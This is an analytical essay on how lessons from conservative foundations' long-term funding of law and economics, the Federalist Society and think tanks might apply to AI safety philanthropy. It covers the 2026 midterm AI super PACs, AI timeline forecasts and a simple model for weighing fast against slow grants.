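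One former employee partly blamed funders for the centre's closure, estimating that less than 3 percent of AI safety money went to advocacy and that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The former employee also admitted that the centre had hired too quickly and that disagreements over direction had contributed to two founding staff members leaving. People familiar with the funding thought those mistakes mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The centre may simply have been a weak organisation, but its closure left no group promoting a full licensing bill in Congress.

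Coefficient Giving has since put more effort into Washington. Its new head of public policy, Caleb Watney, is taking over American AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser and also oversees government relations. In Coefficient Giving's announcement, Watney said philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people in the room, which is close to Friedman's advice. Watney himself studied economics at George Mason and held a fellowship at Mercatus, both of which received Koch funding.

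People also move between government, funders and companies. Zachary Atran advised Congressman Ted Lieu on AI before becoming a policy adviser at Coefficient Giving in March 2026 (Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*). Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, went to OpenAI in June (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). Donor-funded congressional fellowships add to this movement. Every side values experience in government, so a funder that trains policy experts may also be training its opponents' staff.

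Conservatives disagree about AI regulation. Mercatus and other libertarians generally want few rules, while populists such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon distrust the AI companies. After the November elections, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, urged Republicans to turn the president's voluntary AI accord with the companies into law (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

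### The November 2026 elections

The 2026 midterms were the first general election in which AI committees spent heavily. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counted $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, used a different tracker and counted $72.3 million by 6 November. In Gage's count, committees that want stronger rules outspent those that favour light regulation by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

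Leading the Future, the largest industry network, wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants binding safety rules and relies heavily on OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic did not allow its gifts to be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because money for lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns.

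| Committees | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for advanced AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All their targets lost |
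| Alliance for a Better Future | Pro-AI Republicans in the Senate | All three of its candidates lost |

The most expensive fight was an earlier Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent more on this race than Olin gave the Federalist Society over two decades, even after adjusting for inflation.

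Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a seat in the House of Representatives with Public First's support. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

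These results are hard to credit to the committees. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races, and the party won control of Congress. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, many of which they would surely have won without AI money. Gage counts eleven defeats for the targets of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted the same Ohio senator, so only ten people lost, and nine of them were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

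Exit polls are also inconclusive. In one, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #85*, that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

Committees can also improve their record by backing candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that AI donors copied, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), crypto and AI committees together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

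Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. An election committee sees its results within months, far sooner than a law school programme does, but may learn little from them.

### A popular movement or expert advice

People who want AI safety laws disagree about whether they need a popular movement. Those who think they do point to the companies' lobbyists, and argue that a good research paper doesn't reduce the political risk a legislator takes by opposing a rich industry. The veto of SB 1047 persuaded some advocates that experts alone would keep losing. The Center for AI Policy's director estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so even sympathetic offices may never read the research unless voters raise the subject.

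The policy writer Anton Leicht argued the opposite before the midterms, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht's argument starts from the fact that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be demanding something impossible. Experts can revise a proposal quickly, but members of a movement may see a revision as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling.

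Leicht also expects other causes to take over. He thinks few people will march about loss of control over AI, so organisers would recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, who would then set the agenda. Politicians could satisfy them with rules that do little for safety. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, and shared donors would make that harder. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode.

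The midterms partly support Leicht. Data centres were the issue that most visibly moved voters, and a town can reject a data centre without making any AI system safer. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe a dispute among safety advocates over their central demand, with some wanting companies to stop advancing AI and others wanting the most responsible companies to stay ahead. But Leicht feared that a movement would waste the public's sympathy, and the public has since become more hostile to the industry. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026), head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, declared that "the pro-human movement is winning".

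Opponents can effectively answer any such claim by saying that rich donors manufactured the movement. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article hostile to AI regulation, makes this charge against Humans First, which describes itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising where they worked, and that the centre had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Joe Allen, a correspondent on Bannon's programme, co-founded the group.

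The article doesn't show that any of the $12 million went to Humans First, and it quotes no response from the group. It also concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration, may hold their views sincerely. Its strongest point is that if the group's website didn't disclose the founders' employer, supporters could not judge whether it mattered.

Supporters of movement-building reply that public support counts in elections no matter who encouraged it. Leicht answers that politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sign of what millions of other voters think, and will ignore the activists if a donor assembled them. He gives the example of 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. They believed the opposition to the ban was genuine, and he thinks evidence of a donor's campaign would have weakened it.

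Americans for Prosperity faced the same accusation for years. In one sense it was true, since donors supplied most of the money and managers chose the issues. But its volunteers were real conservatives, and the organisation still grew. It could withstand the criticism because Republican politicians already shared its general outlook and wanted its donors' support. AI safety groups need votes from both parties, so they have more to lose from hiding their founders or funders, and publishing the names would do them very little harm.

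## Testing whether the foundations caused the change

American policy moved to the right in many areas while the Olin, Scaife and Koch foundations were paying for conservative ideas. We can't observe what would have happened without their money, so we can't know how much of the change it caused. But we can check whether other causes explain the same events, and whether donors who used similar methods elsewhere got similar results.

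### Why admirers and critics agree

John J. Miller, a writer for National Review, argues in his history of the Olin Foundation, *A Gift of Freedom*, that the foundation had a strong influence. He compares the conservative intellectual movement to a car race in which virtually every vehicle has an Olin bumper sticker (quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bankrolling Conservatism*, 2005). He attributes the foundation's success partly to its united board, its patience and its decision to close. His comparison shows how many people Olin funded, but to establish its influence he would also have to show that they would have done less without Olin.

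The journalist Jane Mayer reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side. She said in Salon's *They see themselves as heroes* (2016) that in the 1980s even Reagan's staff regarded some of the activists in her book *Dark Money* as fringe. She says enormous sums of money and "ingenious planning" moved them to the centre of the Republican Party.

Mayer's most specific evidence concerns universities. In *How Right-Wing Billionaires Infiltrated Higher Education* (2016), she reports that Olin paid 83 percent of the costs of all law and economics programmes at American law schools from 1985 to 1989. If that is right, few other donors were ready to pay for the programmes at the time. She also reports that 56 of the 88 Olin fellows at a Harvard programme went on to teach at leading universities, but this is weaker evidence because people who win Harvard fellowships often become professors anyway.

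Both writers have reasons to credit the donors with the change. Miller received an Olin grant to research his book, and *A Gift of Freedom*, the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of the book, criticizes him for tending to ignore other economic and social forces. Mayer told Salon that she wanted to show "the money has impact", and her warning about rich donors matters only if they are powerful. She also takes much of her Olin history from Miller and calls his book a treasure trove. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be.

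Liberal fundraisers also had a reason to credit a conservative master plan, and they found one in Lewis Powell's 1971 memorandum to the Chamber of Commerce. Washington Monthly's *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (2016), by Mark Schmitt, recounts that people forgot the memo for about thirty years and that most histories of the right omitted it. Then Rob Stein, a former Clinton administration official, included it in a presentation for liberal donors that helped inspire the Democracy Alliance.

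In *The Legend of the Powell Memo* (The American Prospect, 2005), Schmitt looked for the memo's effects and found a fairly clear path to the Pacific Legal Foundation but little else. Powell wanted the Chamber to do most of the work, which it never did. Schmitt wrote that there was "no plan, just a lot of people writing their own memos", with some successes and a lot of wasted money.

Mayer's one piece of evidence for a plan is Scaife's unpublished memoir, which describes a small club he and Powell belonged to, whose members wanted to change American politics. The memoir shows that a major donor knew Powell, but not that other donors and founders followed a shared plan.

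Conservatives' estimates of the foundations' influence seem to depend on whom they are answering. George Leef, in *The "Right-wing Billionaires are Going to Take Over Higher Education" Hobgoblin*, replies to Mayer that donors can only slightly widen the range of views students hear. Leslie Lenkowsky, a veteran of conservative philanthropy, takes a position between Leef's and Miller's in the Washington Examiner's *Money at Work*. He thinks Olin had more influence per dollar than the Ford Foundation, but describes it as "not quite changing America" and says it left most campuses much as they were. Lenkowsky is more believable than either Miller or Leef because he is an insider who admires the foundation and still limits his claims about it.

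### Inflation and the loss of faith in Keynesian policy

After the Second World War, many governments followed the economist John Maynard Keynes and used spending and taxes to limit unemployment. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and the usual remedies for one made the other worse. In *Masters of the Universe*, a history of free-market politics in Britain and America, Stedman Jones (2014) argues that the victory of free-market politics was not inevitable and depended on the economic crises of the 1970s and the left's acceptance that policy had to change.

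The order of events supports him. The historian Jennifer Burns, reviewing the book in The American Prospect, points out that free-market reforms began under the left. President Jimmy Carter worked with Senator Edward Kennedy to deregulate airlines and trucking, and Labour governments in Britain cut spending before Margaret Thatcher took office. Olin turned to political giving only in 1973, so its money can hardly have produced Carter's reforms.

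But Milton Friedman's colleagues at the University of Chicago influenced Carter, and older donors such as the Volker Fund had supported free-market scholars there. The crisis made politicians look for new policies, and the earlier funding helped determine which they found.

The 2008 financial crisis is a rough comparison. Many people on the left expected it to discredit free markets, but no lasting turn to the left followed. Open Philanthropy suggests that no competing system was ready to take over. That fits Friedman's view that a crisis changes policy only when someone has prepared an alternative. But by 2008 free markets also had think tanks to defend them, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the left lacked ideas or faced better-organised opponents.

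### Whether business would have paid anyway

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's history, thinks the biggest reason free-market economics succeeded may be that it benefits large companies and rich people. If so, companies might have paid for the same ideas without the foundations. William Schambra made the same point.

However, companies often wouldn't pay. A writer in Philanthropy Daily, who was an intern at the American Enterprise Institute in the late 1970s, recalls scholars warning chief executives at its seminars that many activists wanted to destroy capitalism. The executives often left determined to fight, but backed down once they were back at work and their marketing staff told them that political controversy might hurt sales.

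Companies also had an economic reason not to fund this research. Every company gains from a lower corporate tax, whether or not it funded the research supporting the cut, so each would prefer that others pay. A foundation with a political mission doesn't have that incentive. This makes it less likely that business would have replaced all of Olin's money, though it might have replaced some.

Business did not always want the same policies either. In *The Popular Origins of Neoliberalism in the Reagan Tax Cut of 1981*, the sociologist Monica Prasad (2012) studied a law that people often attribute to business lobbying or to conservative economists. Her summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Ronald Reagan Taught Republicans to Love Tax Cuts*, reports that business leaders at first opposed the cuts in individual tax rates, the largest part of the package. The administration won them over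 by adding large business tax cuts, which it sharply reduced a year later.

Prasad also found that Reagan's original budgets did not rely on the economist Arthur Laffer's claim that lower tax rates would raise revenue. She thinks the main attraction of tax cuts was their popularity with voters, as long as nobody mentioned deficits or cuts to particular programmes. This is evidence against the influence of donors as well as business, since a popular tax cut needs less help from think tanks.

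The distinction between foundations and business is also partly artificial. Mayer notes that when John Olin changed the purpose of his foundation in 1973, his company was involved in several serious disputes over its environmental practices. He may have been defending a principle, his company or both.

### Voters who had already moved

Schambra thinks progressive policy had caused its own defeat before the conservative foundations could contribute to it. In his account, its supporters had come to trust experts over elected politicians. The War on Poverty of the 1960s applied a barely tested social science theory to American cities, and conflict followed. Student radicals and the segregationist George Wallace both attacked rule by distant experts, with no help from conservative think tanks. The American Enterprise Institute, one of the few that existed then, had little influence even over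 Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964.

Schambra applies the argument to elections in *The Failure of Conservative Philanthropy?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008). Millions of Democrats in the South and in northern working-class districts turned against busing, affirmative action and other policies that they felt judges and officials had imposed on them. Evangelical Christians joined them later. Schambra believes these voters, rather than the think tanks, brought conservatives to power.

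There is better evidence for the South. Using newly available survey data, Kuziemko and Washington's *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?* (2018) found that the departure of voters with conservative views on race explains all of the Democratic Party's decline among white southerners from 1958 to 1980. Income growth and opinions on other policies explain essentially none of it. For most of that period, Olin had not yet begun its political giving.

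This is the best evidence against the claim that the foundations brought conservatives to power, but it has less to do with what conservatives did in office. Richard Nixon won two elections with the help of many of these voters, yet as president he created the Environmental Protection Agency, imposed wage and price controls, and put Powell on the Supreme Court, where Powell became a moderate. Reagan had many more conservative scholars and lawyers to choose from. He also faced a different economy, so the contrast with Nixon is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that elections decide who governs and that donors can influence what the winners do.

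### Luck

Some of the most important events depended on chance. Jimmy Carter served four years without a vacancy on the Supreme Court, while Donald Trump filled three seats in his first term. If a few justices had retired or died at other times, the Federalist Society would look much less successful today, even with the same donors.

Stedman Jones thinks free-market policy might have remained a temporary response to a crisis if Carter and the Labour government had won re-election. Kelly (2012), in *Book Review*, finds no single explanation in Stedman Jones's book and concludes that it raises questions about "the interplay between ideas, institutions and luck".

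Donors can prepare for lucky opportunities, and the foundations did. Preparation improves the odds of success, but one history isn't enough to estimate by how much, because a donor who prepared equally well for an opportunity that never came would have left little for historians to study.

### How much policy changed

These explanations all depend on conservatives having won, and Schambra was not sure they had. In his 2008 article he quotes a list of what happened during four supposedly conservative decades, including the environmental movement and its regulations, affirmative action, liberal abortion law, strict rules on smoking and car safety, new rights for disabled people, and a growing share of Americans whose health insurance the federal government paid for.

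The Cato Institute's *Book Review*, a libertarian response to Stedman Jones, adds that federal spending outside defence rose by 61 percent under Reagan, before adjusting for inflation. The American economy grew by about three quarters over the same years, also before adjusting for inflation, so this spending fell slightly as a share of the economy. Reagan slowed the growth of government but did not reverse it. Libertarians also have a reason to deny that their ideas won, because critics blame those ideas for the 2008 crisis.

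Schambra, writing just after Barack Obama's election, expected progressives to keep control of the professions that shape policy. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Conservative lawyers had worked towards both rulings for decades. Someone judging their donors would have rated the same grants much lower in 2008 than in 2024.

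Donald Trump's rise is harder to credit to the foundations. Daniel Schmidt and Michael Hartmann, who both worked for the Bradley Foundation, Olin's close ally, recall in *Lessons in Conservative Philanthropy* (2018) that National Review published a special issue against Trump in February 2016. Many of the issue's contributors worked at centres, think tanks and magazines that foundations had funded, but Republican voters still nominated Trump.

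The same article makes a better case for influence on one local policy. In 1955, Friedman proposed school vouchers, which let parents spend public money at private schools. Bradley and Olin later supported a Brookings Institution study of the idea, and Bradley strongly backed the voucher programme that Milwaukee, its home city, adopted in the 1990s. Others can check this claim because it is limited to a specific programme and donor.

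Schambra thinks the foundations' distinctive achievement was supporting scholarship on the American founding. He argues that before this scholarship, conservatives had borrowed their economics from Austria and their respect for tradition from England. Studies of the *Federalist Papers* and of Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, let them defend both markets and religion as American.

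Schambra may be wrong about how important this scholarship was, even if he is right that nobody else would have paid for it. Reagan united religious and free-market voters in 1980, when the foundations had been funding the scholarship for only a few years. Schambra does not test whether the coalition would have split without it, and he spent much of his career at institutions that supported it.

### Selection by success

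People study these foundations because their side won. Suppose 50 groups of donors each support scholars patiently for thirty years, and five of them see their ideas become law. Historians write books about those five. A reader sees that every group in the books was patient and concludes that patience works, without hearing about the 45 patient groups that failed. To learn whether patience helps, the reader would need to compare the success rates of patient and impatient donors.

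No such count exists, but a few other fields offer some evidence. Muehlhauser looked at cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, both of which stayed small after clashing with established scientists. Philanthropists largely kept both going for decades, so neither field failed because its donors gave up early. Cryonics began in the 1960s, but only about 250 people had been frozen by 2017. When the American government launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly passed over Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

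Muehlhauser calls his account of these two cases a set of rough impressions, and some of the history of cryonics comes from a supporter of it. He also doubts that the quarrels with other scientists made much difference, because the ideas may be unworkable. We can therefore learn little from the cases about which tactics to avoid, though they do show that patient money is not enough.

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, is the best comparison on the other side. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders, including the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, had spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. They paid for institutes, scholars and workshops, much as Olin did.

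The foundations that supported bioethics were also lucky, because American doctors' main association had declined to rule on ethical questions. When courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to the philosophers and theologians whom the foundations had supported. A historian whom Muehlhauser quotes says that European medical societies kept their authority over ethics and that bioethicists remained much less important there, although European hospitals had the same new technologies. Funders seem to gain much more influence when the existing experts have left a question open.

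By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had given $451 million to support geriatrics, the medicine of old age. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money. Counting law and economics, that makes three academic fields that donors probably helped to build. But he chose his cases partly for the quality of the available histories, and fields that grew are more likely to have good ones.

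### Whether AI safety lacks rich beneficiaries

If free-market economics spread because it suited rich people, AI safety funders may get less from the same methods. Strict safety rules would cost AI companies money, while the benefits would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born, who can't fund advocacy for the rules.

Environmentalism had the same disadvantage and grew anyway. The share of Americans who named air and water pollution as a problem deserving more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Most of the main environmental laws were passed in the 1960s and 1970s, although many of them cost large companies money.

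So a cause can succeed without rich people who stand to gain from it. But environmentalism did not succeed mainly through the patient strategy of a few large donors. Foundations gave early money to almost every new environmental group, but the largest ones got most of their support from individuals and small donors. Local people organised most of the about 12,000 events on the first Earth Day in 1970. One of the movement's most useful legal tools came from a vaguely worded law on environmental impact statements that the main groups had barely noticed.

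Like environmentalism, AI safety faces opposition from rich companies because it asks them to accept limits. But it currently depends on a few large funders and has no comparable membership. Environmental groups could also recruit members more easily because people could see and smell pollution, while AI safety concerns a risk that hasn't happened yet.

AI safety does have rich supporters, though, many of whom made their money from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Not all of that will go to AI safety, and pledged money has not yet been given. But together with Anthropic's $40 million for Public First and the OpenAI Foundation's planned grants, the pledges make a general shortage of money unlikely.

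These donors still have financial interests. Anthropic's staff would lose money if a law stopped the company from developing more powerful models, and might gain from rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. They can sincerely want safer AI and still prefer funding technical research to funding a campaign to halt development. So the ideas most likely to lack money are those that would cost every AI company a great deal. A funder whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies could do more good by funding those ideas than by adding to research that already has support.

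### Which claims are well supported

The evidence is much better for the foundations' effects on particular institutions than for their effect on the country. The table lists the best-supported claim first.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Manne's course changed how judges ruled | The Ash, Chen and Naidu study, which compares judges who attended at different times | The size is uncertain, and Olin was one of many funders |
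| Olin helped law and economics to spread faster | It paid most of the programmes' costs in the late 1980s | The field was already growing |
| Early donors made the Federalist Society possible | Olin and a small allied fund gave over half of its first $103,000 | Another donor might have replaced them |
| Foundations helped to bring about welfare reform and school vouchers | Grants to the authors and to local programmes | Politicians and other advocates also mattered |
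| Scholarship on the founding held conservatives together | Schambra's account as an insider | Nobody has tested it |
| The foundations moved the whole country to the right | The money and the change came in the same decades | Inflation, voters' views on race and luck explain much of it |

Liberal foundations held $38.4 billion in 2014, and conservative ones held $7.4 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy's War of Ideas* (2017). The amount of money alone therefore can't explain why the conservatives won, which makes it tempting to copy their methods.

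Steven Teles thinks the most serious mistake would be to make "carbon copies of conservatives' organizational apparatus, mimicking rather than learning". His warning is stronger because the movement's success is hard to explain, so someone who copies everything will also copy the parts that didn't contribute to it.

Teles does think some habits are worth learning, including a willingness to change ideas instead of only marketing them better. Conservative lawyers began with judicial restraint, the view that judges should mostly defer to legislatures. After years of argument, many moved to original intent, or what the framers of the Constitution wanted, and then to original meaning, or what its words meant to the public at the time. Their donors paid for these debates even though the debates had little short-term benefit. An AI safety funder could do the same by paying informed critics to challenge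 the field's main assumptions about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and by continuing to support researchers who change their minds.

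## Dividing money between slow and fast work under AI timelines

Conservative lawyers debated for years before moving from judicial restraint to original meaning, and their donors were able to wait. An AI safety funder may not have that much time. How much it should spend on slow work depends on how long such work takes and how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive.

### How long the conservative programmes took

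A payoff lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. The table gives two lags for each programme, from its opening to an early result and to a later one.

| Programme | Clock starts | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manne's course for judges | 1976, first course | Judges rule differently within about a year of attending | Late 1990s: a judge who took the course sits in about half of circuit cases (over 20 years) |
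| Olin's law school programmes | Early 1980s, first grants to elite schools | 1989: programmes at eight more universities (under 10 years) | About 2013: students of the late 1980s reach the usual age for new judges (about 30 years) |
| Federalist Society | 1982, first conference | About 1985: founders work for Reagan's attorney general (3 years) | 2022: the Supreme Court ends the constitutional right to abortion (40 years) |
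| Second-generation law firms | 1989 and 1991, founding | 1995: the Center for Individual Rights wins in the Supreme Court (6 years) | 2005: the Institute for Justice wins its case on wine sales (14 years) |

The dates show when each result came, but other causes contributed to every result. Nobody has measured when Olin's law students changed the courts, so that date is an estimate based on a hypothetical student who graduated in 1988 at 25 and became a federal judge at 50.

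The judges' course worked fastest because its students already held power. Olin made its first grant to Manne's centre in 1974, and counting from then adds only two years. But some of the effects faded. Ash and colleagues found that judges clearly used more economics language for about three years after the course, and that the rise in prison sentences was clear for only two. The change in votes against regulatory agencies lasted. An effect that fades in four years would last long enough for a donor who expects transformative AI in three, but a donor who expects it in fifteen would have to keep paying for the course to be repeated.

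The lag between funding conservative law firms and winning in court is much longer if measured from the movement's first attempt. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in 1973, so donors had been funding conservative litigation for 22 years when the Center for Individual Rights won in 1995. A funder who copies the Center's corrected design can skip most of the sixteen years before the Center opened.

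The Federalist Society's forty years depended heavily on when seats on the Supreme Court fell vacant.

AI safety groups in California went from their first bill to a signed law in less than two years. Two years and twenty years are therefore reasonable rough timescales for fast and slow policy work, though many grants fall in between.

### Why Olin set a closing date

A foundation can spend its money quickly on work that pays off slowly, as the Olin Foundation did. John Olin gave it 25 years from his death to close, and it closed two years early.

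Olin was afraid that later trustees would abandon his aims. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down* says he was influenced by Julius Rosenwald, an early advocate of spending a foundation's assets within a generation of its donor's death. It also names Henry Ford II, who resigned from the Ford Foundation's board around the start of 1977 because he thought it had moved too far from his family's intentions. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Olin did not want his foundation to outlast the trustees who best understood his ideals. The staff began planning to close it after the death of William Simon, the president he had chosen.

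James Piereson, who managed the Olin Foundation's closure, thought the deadline had worked. In USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *James Piereson*, he recalls that because the trustees had a fixed term, "there was really never any temptation to depart from the mission". According to Philanthropy Roundtable, Olin also feared tighter regulation of foundations after a tax law of the late 1960s and wanted to concentrate his spending to get large results quickly.

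The Olin Foundation's wind-down was orderly. National Review reported in April 2005 that the board would approve its last grants that autumn and let its staff go by the end of the year, and that a few payments would continue until perhaps 2008.

Other conservative donors chose the same course. Howard Husock of the Manhattan Institute, writing in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, studied 64 foundations that fund policy work. Eight on the right and seven on the left planned to close. Those on the right were spending nearly 15 percent of their assets a year, compared with 7.6 percent for those on the left and a legal minimum of 5 percent. Husock attributes the difference partly to fear of ideological drift, since he found no major foundation that had started on the left and moved to the right.

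Closing is still uncommon among foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today* cites a survey in which 13 percent of family foundations had a limited lifespan, up four percentage points from a decade earlier.

The deadline protected Olin's aims but did not speed up the results. The foundation had been closed for fifteen years when Amy Coney Barrett, a former Olin fellow, joined the Supreme Court. By then it could not help its grantees use what they had gained or correct anything that had gone wrong.

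### Why Good Ventures wants to spend faster

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's PACS centre, Tuna said they were approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up the foundation's assets. She did not give a closing date.

Tuna's reasons are different from Olin's. She and Moskovitz are alive and still choose their advisers, so they have less reason to worry about disloyal trustees. Delay bothers her more. Their advisers identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019, then held back, partly to wait for more data. Lead damages children's brains permanently, and Tuna said "those are years we can't get back". She said AI gradually came to feel urgent as she watched the technology advance and listened to colleagues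 who worked on it.

But Tuna also defends research that may take decades, citing the birth control pill and the Green Revolution in farming as speculative bets that succeeded. In his 2025 letter, Berger quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1965 that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Good Ventures wants to spend faster without giving up slow projects, so it still has to decide how to divide its money between fast and slow work.

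### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Some prominent forecasts of AI timelines became much shorter in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

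Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters now thought an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance that an AI able to replace the research staff would arrive before 2029.

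Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he thinks people then changed their forecasts too much. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at this research may still lack the data it needs to master other jobs. He also suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

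Tadepalli also doubts the claims about productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to an older one, they typically said 40 percent of their colleagues. Tadepalli thinks that implies a gain of about 1.3 times.

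The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A larger panel of experts expected a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel did reach that agreement, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25 percent chance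 by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, said 2047.

Another question in the survey comes closer to the definition of transformative AI. Experts gave a combined 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture.

The survey predates METR's assessment, and its panel tended to underestimate AI progress. The typical expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts had done so to a lesser degree, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

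That is a good reason to expect AI sooner than the panel did. But it doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, because someone can be right about software tests and wrong about when AI will transform society. The short forecasts are also unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. A funder can't redesign a twenty-year programme every quarter, so it needs a plan that works reasonably well for several arrival dates.

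### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose that transformative AI has a constant yearly chance *h* of arriving, and that a grant has a payoff lag of *L* years. The chance that the work matures before the AI arrives is:

*chance of maturing first = exp(−hL)*

The median arrival time *M* is easier to think about than *h*. AI has a 50% chance of arriving by *M*, so exp(−*hM*) = 1/2, which gives *h* = 0.693 ÷ *M*.

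With a median of 5 years, *h* is 0.693 ÷ 5, or about 0.139. A grant with a two-year lag then has a chance of maturing in time of exp(−0.139 × 2), or about 76 percent. With a twenty-year lag, the chance is exp(−0.139 × 20), or about 6.25 percent. To be an equally good choice, the slow grant must be worth about 12 times as much as the fast one if both mature in time.

With a median of 15 years, *h* falls to 0.046. The chances become 91 percent for the fast grant and 40 percent for the slow one, so the slow grant needs to be worth only 2.3 times as much.

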